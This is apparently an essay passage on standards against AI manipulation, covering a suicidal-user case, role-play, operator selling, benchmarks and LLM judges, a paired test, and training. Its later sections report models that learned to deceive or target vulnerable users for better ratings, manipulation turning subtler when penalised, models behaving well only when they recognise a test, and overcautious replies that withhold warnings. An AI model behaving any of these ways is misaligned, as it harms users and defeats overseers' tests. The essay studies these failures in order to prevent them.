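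Two smaller additions concern the eighth standard. Being able to check advice has to include checking it with other people, so an assistant should never discourage someone from asking a friend, a doctor or a competitor. In one of El-Sayed and colleagues' examples, an AI system manipulates a person into believing they have no friends, and the person harms themselves. El-Sayed and colleagues also say that arguments in language the listener can't understand are closer to disguised manipulation than to rational persuasion. If an assistant answers Ana's question about the loan with a page of financial terms that are correct but that she can't understand, it hasn't really let her check anything.

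Even with these additions, the standards don't prevent every harm. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harms, which come from how a system persuades, from outcome harms, which come from what people then do. An AI system could give someone honest reasons to eat more healthily, and the person could develop an eating disorder. That harm would not involve manipulation, so developers need other safety rules for such cases. When the paper appeared, companies had mostly concentrated on outcomes, so rules about process would add to their existing policies, not replace them.

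### A suicidal user

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do when principles conflict. Four kinds of conversation create such conflicts among the eight standards.

The most serious case is a user who says he is going to kill himself. The assistant should try to change his decision, and nobody should call that manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a case with the opposite outcome, in which a Belgian man died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him.

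The rule about accepting a refusal needs an exception when a user may be suicidal. If he says he won't call a crisis line, the assistant shouldn't drop the subject as it would with Ana's warranty, because suicide is irreversible and he may feel differently in a few hours. It can ask whether he is safe and suggest other steps, such as moving away from danger or asking someone to sit with him. It also has no duty to supply facts that would help him hurt himself, because the rule about selecting facts exists to help people choose well.

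The other standards still apply. The assistant could say, "What you've told me is serious, so let's stay with it. Are you in immediate danger? If you are, please call the emergency number now, and ask someone to stay with you." It shouldn't say, "You'll ruin your mother's life, and I won't talk to you again if you do this." Someone who already thinks he is a burden may hear the appeal to guilt as another accusation, and the threat takes away a conversation he is still willing to have. The assistant also shouldn't say that help is on its way unless it is, because he needs to be able to believe what it tells him next.

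### Role-play and requested debate

A user might ask an assistant to play a dishonest car dealer so that she can practise saying no. The character can invent a rival buyer and sulk when she refuses. This doesn't break the standards, because she asked for it and knows the buyer doesn't exist. The standards apply to what the system gives her reason to believe or do outside the role-play.

However, role-play can affect a user's real life. A companion character might beg her not to log off, and she could lose an hour by staying. The dealer in the practice session might start selling her an actual car. When the user steps out of the role, by saying she has to go or asking a factual question, the assistant should step out of it too.

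Similarly, if a student preparing for a debate asks for the strongest case against nuclear power, the assistant may leave out the case in favour, since the student asked for one side. But it shouldn't invent statistics, because the student may repeat them believing they are true. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's rule allows users and developers to explicitly ask a model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want this from what it thinks they would like to hear. Without that limit, a model could tell each voter only what suits their existing views.

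### Selling for a paying operator

An operator is a business, like Ana's dealer, that builds a product on a developer's model. The dealer is entitled to an assistant that promotes its cars. The assistant needn't tell Ana about cheaper cars across town, just as a human salesman needn't, but it has to tell her about the timing belt on the car she is considering. The dealer may keep the size of its commission private, but it may not have the assistant deny that the dealer earns one.

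The standard about changing advice is harder for a seller to meet. A dealer probably doesn't want its own assistant to say that a car isn't worth the price. It could avoid this by telling the assistant to give information without recommendations. But if the assistant does recommend cars, it can't keep recommending one after seeing the report on the gearbox.

OpenAI's 2025 version allowed developers "broad latitude", reasoning that those who imposed overly restrictive rules on users would be less competitive. That is plausible for restrictions that users notice, such as a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything except cars. The reasoning is much weaker for manipulation, because Ana won't take her business elsewhere over a drawback she never heard about, and the dealer who hid it may sell more cars. OpenAI also notes in that version that users may not know about a developer's instructions,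 and that users and developers may have different goals. In a later explanation of its approach, OpenAI writes that fairness depends on people knowing why an AI system behaves as it does towards them, so that they can question it. Ana can question the assistant's behaviour only if it will tell her who it is selling for.

### A user who asks to be pushed

Some people want an AI system to pressure them. El-Sayed and colleagues report widespread demand for persuasive techniques in coaching, weight management and learning new skills. A man training for a marathon might tell his assistant, "Don't let me skip a run, whatever excuse I give." If he later says he is staying in, a strict rule to accept every refusal would prevent the assistant from giving him the help he asked for.

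His request can change what counts as a refusal. The assistant should agree with him beforehand on what it may push him about, how hard, and how he can stop it, perhaps with a set phrase. On Tuesday it can answer, "You asked me not to accept rain as an excuse. Shoes on, and you can turn back after ten minutes." It should stop if he uses the phrase, or if he says his knee hurts even without the phrase, because that is new evidence about whether running is a good idea.

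A runner who asks an assistant to push him has agreed to pressure, but not to false information. The assistant shouldn't tell him, for example, that one missed run will undo a month of training. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who adds body shaming to good scientific reasons for exercise, and a request to be pushed doesn't obviously cover body shaming either.

The runner's permission should also apply only to the situation in which he gave it. KIberblick reports that under OpenAI's new rules, a model shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. The runner's assistant therefore doesn't have permission to be just as hard on him about his spending.

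### Would the rules make assistants bland?

An assistant can follow these eight rules and still give a useful opinion. The assistant in Ana's examples tells her that it wouldn't pay €7,000 for the car and explains why. Holding back such an opinion isn't neutral, as section 2 showed with the doctor who said nothing about the dye. Some rules can lead an assistant to list considerations without ever saying anything useful, and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" probably would if a model took it seriously.

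Mowshowitz has a different complaint about blandness. When OpenAI cut its guidance on style, it removed sections telling models to be curious and to love humanity, which he argues were never just matters of style. The eight standards don't require removing such guidance, since an assistant can be funny, warm or blunt and still have grounds for what it says.

When the facts are weak, an honest assistant will be less persuasive than a dishonest one, as the experiments on conspiracy theories in section 8 showed. This applies to a good cause with thin evidence as well as to a doubtful product, and people who run good causes may find that frustrating.

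### Is benevolent manipulation sometimes right?

Most of us can imagine manipulating someone for their own good and not regretting it. El-Sayed and colleagues, citing Noggle, say that manipulation is wrong in itself but that other moral considerations can sometimes outweigh the wrong. If a lie would certainly save someone's life, it is hard to insist that a friend should tell the truth.

An AI system is rarely in the friend's position. It often knows little about the person, and the same push can help one user and harm another. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of calorie tracking, which can help one person reach a healthy weight but endanger someone who is already underweight. A friend who lies will usually see how things turn out and can apologise, whereas an AI system may never hear from the user again, and nobody reviews most of its conversations.

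The number of conversations matters too. Suppose a system has 100 million conversations a day and lies in one out of every 10,000 because it concludes that a lie would help. That is 10,000 lies a day. Even if the system is right 95% of the time, 500 of those lies don't help the people it deceives. Once people know that the system lies when it thinks a lie is good for them, they also have a reason to doubt its honest warnings, which are most of what makes it useful in an emergency. A defender of benevolent manipulation can answer that the other 9,500 people are better off, but this leaves out the effect on everyone else.

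For these reasons, an AI system should not manipulate people even when it predicts that doing so would do good. This will sometimes lead to a worse result than a well-judged lie would have. But otherwise the system would decide for itself when people are better off deceived, and the people it deceived could not correct it.

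## How can these standards be trained and tested?

Developers cannot read millions of conversations to check whether an AI system meets the eight standards, so testers usually rely on a judge, a second language model that labels any manipulative cues in each reply. Testers give the judge written definitions and a few examples, and check its labels against human labels.

### Judges and their main flaw

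Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge on two sets of replies. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts. The other set consisted largely of borderline replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The judge agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time on this set, and the raters rejected about 30% of the cues it reported.

Accuracy can also look high just because a cue is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 replies contain a guilt trip. A judge that always answers "no" is right about 95 of them and finds nothing. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

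κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For this useless judge, both kinds of agreement are 0.95, so κ is 0. A perfect judge scores 1. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the judges it tested agreed with people on 89% of labels for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but had a κ of only 0.27.

A more serious problem is that a judge can apply a definition correctly and still flag an honest reply as manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to guilt as making people feel that they have acted wrongly or harmed others. That definition covers the friend's warning in section 2, which tells a drunk man he could kill a child on the way home. Their definition of false urgency mentions emphasising a limited timeframe, which an honest reminder of a real deadline also does. A developer who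 trained a model to avoid every flagged reply would teach it to withhold accurate warnings.

Their definition of fear appeals is better because it requires an exaggerated or invented danger, but the judge can't apply it from the reply alone. "This gearbox could lock up on the motorway" is an accurate warning if a mechanic found that fault, and fearmongering if he found nothing wrong. To check whether a claim is true and whether the feeling it arouses fits the stakes, the judge needs the facts of the case, such as the mechanic's report, the date an offer really ends and the commission the dealer earns.

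Model judges have often raised false alarms. In tests on *MentalManip* (2024), a collection of dialogues, many from films, GPT-4 Turbo labelled 73 of 184 harmless dialogues as manipulative, and the smaller Llama-2-13B labelled 176. Current models probably do better, but they may still lack good examples to learn from. Annotators for *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), a study of how models detect manipulation, warned that having too few harmless examples leads to false alarms. Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, found no existing dataset that labelled messages as either rational persuasion or manipulation.

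Judges also miss many manipulation tactics. *SELF-PERCEPT* tested whether a model could name the tactics in the *MentalManip* dialogues. With each of four prompting methods, the model found at most 14% of the cases of denial, evasion, feigned innocence or rationalisation.

### What the existing tests measure

The simplest tests send a model one message and judge its reply. Kran and colleagues wrote 660 prompts that invite dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own intentions. One prompt asks for the best chatbot available, to see whether the model favours its maker's products. Others ask the model to correct a sentence's grammar, to see whether it also changes the meaning. Dark patterns appeared in 48% of the replies from 14 models.

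That figure depends heavily on which model labels the replies. It comes from GPT-4o's labels, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels for the same replies give 43% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's give 32%. The prompts are also designed to provoke bad behaviour, so none of these figures measures how often ordinary users encounter it.

DarkBench counts some harmful replies that don't manipulate the user, such as a persuasive essay for starvation diets written at the user's request. It leaves out false urgency and shaming people for saying no, because Kran and colleagues thought chatbots rarely did either. Yet five of the six companion apps in section 8 did something similar. De Freitas and colleagues found that these apps replied manipulatively to between 13.5% and 59% of users' farewells. They found no such replies from the sixth app, Flourish, so this behaviour isn't inevitable.

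Tests with longer conversations reveal more. In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) instructed chatbots to manipulate simulated users, persuade them or simply help them. Annotators found manipulation in about 84% of the conversations where the chatbot was told to manipulate. Chatbots told only to persuade also often resorted to frightening users or making them doubt their own perceptions. The conversations where the chatbot was told simply to help provide a useful comparison, but the researchers didn't vary whether the chatbot's advice was good.

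In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran 13,000 conversations between 13 models and a simulated user. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. GPT-4o scored the model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest total scores.

Instructions changed how some models behaved. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy lowered its score for encouraging dependence by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03. With GPT-5.4, neither this instruction nor pressure to steer the user had much effect on how well the simulated user resisted.

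These scores are a poor measure of how much a model manipulates. The judge had instructions not to give a zero lightly and to treat even one extra sentence of empathy as a possible strategy. It could also count apparent neutrality as a way of hiding a preference, so an assistant that fairly described both options risked a higher score. DeepSeek's score for this strategy rose when Yue and colleagues told it to be objective, which they think may reflect cautious wording. After they adjusted for differences in how annotators scored, the judge's totals had a correlation of 0.459 with people's, so one explains only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

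Yue and colleagues also report that simulated users resisted much less when a model's manipulation score was higher, a correlation of −0.89. But the same judge scored both manipulation and resistance. The simulated users also had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the AI exploited a weakness, and real people may respond quite differently.

The live notices in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* greatly reduced a chatbot's influence (section 4). The chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply and passed that plan to the interface that showed the notices, so they didn't rely on a judge. The researchers had also tried a judge that read only the conversation, but it hardly agreed with two human annotators (κ between 0.01 and 0.11), who agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49).

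A company that wants to manipulate its customers won't supply the plan. Every participant talked to a chatbot that had a harmful aim, so nobody knows whether people would reject good advice just as readily if the interface mistakenly labelled an honest adviser as manipulative.

### A paired test

A better test would change only the merits of what the system recommends, and check whether its behaviour changes to match. Testers could build one in six steps:

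1. Choose a decision with a clear right answer. For example, Ana asks a dealer's assistant whether to buy a €7,000 hatchback.
2. Write two versions that differ in one fact. In one, the mechanic's report in the assistant's files says that the gearbox is sound. In the other, it says that the gearbox is failing and will cost €1,800 to repair.
3. Give the assistant the same incentive in both, such as an instruction from the dealer to sell as many cars as possible.
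4. Keep Ana's questions and personality the same, and run each version many times, because a model's replies vary.
5. Give the judge the mechanic's report and ask it to score the advice, any omissions and the emotional tone against the facts.
6. Repeat the test without the incentive. An assistant that still misses the fault may simply be bad at reading reports. If it mentions the fault only when it has nothing to sell, the incentive is the likely cause.

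The table shows invented results for three assistants, each with 100 conversations about the sound car and 100 about the failing one. Like the adviser in section 4, the benevolent manipulator lies to people so that they end up with a good car.

| Number of conversations in which the assistant: | Pushy assistant | Honest assistant | Benevolent manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| recommends the sound car (out of 100) | 95 | 90 | 95 |
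| recommends the failing car (out of 100) | 80 | 10 | 5 |
| leaves out the gearbox fault (out of 100) | 70 | 3 | 60 |
| appeals to fear, guilt or urgency (out of 200) | 40 | 85 | 125 |
| makes such an appeal without support in the facts (out of 200) | 30 | 4 | 120 |

A judge that only counted cues would rank the pushy assistant best, because it would find them in 40 of that assistant's conversations and 85 of the honest assistant's. Most of the honest assistant's appeals are accurate warnings about the gearbox, while the pushy assistant stays cheerful and doesn't mention it.

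The advice score is the reason-sensitivity from section 4, applied to what the assistant recommends. It is 95 − 80 = 15 points for the pushy assistant, 80 for the honest one and 90 for the benevolent manipulator. The benevolent manipulator scores highest here, but its lies show up in the other two measures, omissions and unsupported appeals. Only the honest assistant does well on all three. Testers shouldn't add the scores together, because good advice would then make up for dishonesty.

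A third version, in which the car has an oil leak that costs €40 to fix, would test whether the assistant's concern is proportionate. The assistant should mention the leak but sound much less worried about it than about the gearbox. Testers can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as whether Ana says she no longer trusts her own judgment. If the assistant recommends a more expensive finance plan when she says this, it is probably exploiting her self-doubt.

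Some of the standards need separate checks. Testers could have the simulated Ana turn down a warranty to see whether the assistant accepts her refusal, or have her ask who earns money from the loan. If the assistant can make payments, testers should check whether it asks her before making one.

The method works best where testers can agree on the right answer. It is harder to use for decisions about careers and votes, but testers can still change a relevant fact, such as the salary for a job, and check whether the assistant reports it accurately. Someone should also read a sample of the conversations, because the judge can make mistakes even when it has the facts.

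### Why human trials are still needed

Tests with simulated users can't measure how much a system affects real people, and the system can also behave differently with simulated users. In the Google DeepMind study, a model instructed to manipulate used manipulative cues about twice as often with simulated participants as with real ones. Akbulut and colleagues think this was probably because the two groups behaved differently in conversation.

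Trials also show who is most affected. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons of how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them, so a developer who tested a system only in Britain could misjudge its impact in India.

Manipulative cues don't reliably predict how many minds change, as section 8 showed, so developers have to measure impact separately. They can use the results to decide which problems to fix first. If a false deadline persuades 30 customers in 100 and a misleading comparison persuades one, the deadline is more urgent to fix, but both break the standards. Persuading 50 customers would not be a reason to weaken an accurate warning.

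These trials provide little evidence about the worst cases because of ethical limits. Researchers can risk part of a participant's bonus payment, but they can't let a chatbot try to talk people out of their savings.

### How rewards can teach manipulation

Developers train language models partly by rewarding some replies more than others, which makes the models more likely to produce replies like those that earned high rewards. A reward for a sale, a thumbs-up or the user's agreement doesn't depend on how the model got that result.

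In section 4, both advisers sold 60% of the sound cars, but the honest one sold 15% of the failing cars and the manipulator, who invented a rival buyer, sold 58%. If half the cars are sound and each sale earns 1 point, the honest adviser averages 0.375 points per customer and the manipulator 0.59. Training a chatbot on sales would therefore favour inventing a rival buyer, even if nobody at the company had thought of doing so.

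Suppose the company instead subtracts a point for every failing car sold. The honest adviser then averages 0.225 points and the manipulator only 0.01. But the benevolent manipulator, who sold 90% of the sound cars and 5% of the failing ones, averages 0.425, the most of the three. Rewarding good outcomes can still teach a system to lie, unless the reward also depends on what the system says.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in tasks such as therapy-style conversations and making bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else.

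A model that manipulates only vulnerable users would be hard to catch. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a test on 100 randomly chosen users would include only two of them on average, and would have about a 13% chance of including none. Tests should therefore include many users with the weaknesses that a system could exploit.

Later evidence supports this. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and concluded that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

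Ratings are still useful because people know whether an answer was clear or addressed their question. A developer could also ask for a rating after the user has seen the mechanic's report, which would make inventing a crash less rewarding. But manipulation can itself produce the user's later approval, which is also a weakness of the endorsement test in section 4.

### Penalising tactics or teaching reasons

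Williams and colleagues tried to reduce manipulation by having a judge identify manipulative replies during training, so that the model wouldn't learn from them. They also tried adding ordinary safety training. Both methods helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

The results from *CogManip* may reflect a similar process. Two blunt strategies, insisting on a claim the user has refuted and denying facts the user has described, never appeared in the 13,000 conversations. Vagueness about risks was much more common. Yue and colleagues suggest that standard safety training strongly penalises the blunt strategies, so models turn to less obvious ones. This is plausible, but they didn't train any models to test it.

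A list of banned tactics is still useful. False deadlines, for example, are easy to define and check, and a customer or regulator can point to the rule that a system broke. But a model that has learned only the list may use a tactic that isn't on it, such as inventing a rival buyer or adding a useless warranty to make another look cheap.

Developers can also teach a model the reason for a rule. A false deadline or an invented rival buyer is wrong even when the product is good, because it gives the customer a false reason to hurry. A model that has learned to apply this reason should be able to avoid both tactics and recognize that mentioning a real deadline is fine.

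Some evidence suggests that such training can carry over to new situations. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This nearly eliminated the models' own misbehaviour on a test using fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits.

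The last finding points to a problem with training a model on a manipulation benchmark. Kran and colleagues suggest training models on DarkBench, which might well reduce the dark patterns it covers. But a better score would then be weak evidence that the model had stopped manipulating people, and developers would need a different test to check that.

Teaching reasons may not be enough either. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from Kutasov and colleagues, since one kind of training can generalize further than most.

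Developers should teach the model the reasons behind the standards, but test it on cases that look very different from its training. They could train it to avoid guilt trips and false deadlines in car sales, then run paired tests in another language on misleading comparisons in health advice. If it improves only in car sales conversations, it hasn't learned the general standard.

### Models that recognise a test

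A model might also behave well only when it recognises a test, as in the European Commission's example in section 7. Artificial scenarios make tests easier to recognise. The prompts in *CogManip* gave each model a hidden performance target and a list of the user's vulnerabilities, which few real companies would write so openly. A model that resisted the pressure might have good values, or it might have recognised the test.

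Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by building pairs from real conversations, with users' consent and without their personal details. They can also compare realistic scenarios with obviously artificial ones. If a model leaves out the gearbox fault in 2% of the artificial conversations and 20% of the realistic ones, the 2% figure is weak evidence of how it will treat customers. Developers should also keep checking sampled conversations after release, because no test can reproduce everything that users do.

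### Excessive caution

Training against manipulation can also make a model too careful. If a judge penalises every mention of danger, the model's safest reply is "It depends on your needs", whatever the mechanic found. In the health experiments in section 8, safeguards may have made the model less helpful. Without instructions to manipulate, it scored 2.71 out of 5 for helpfulness on health, compared with 3.90 on finance and 4.25 on public policy.

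The paired test can also detect this problem. An assistant that never recommends either car has an advice score of zero, and one that avoids frightening subjects will leave out the failing gearbox. Developers should count these missing warnings as failures, along with false deadlines and guilt trips. Otherwise, they could train a model to stop pressuring Ana without noticing that it had also stopped telling her about the gearbox.
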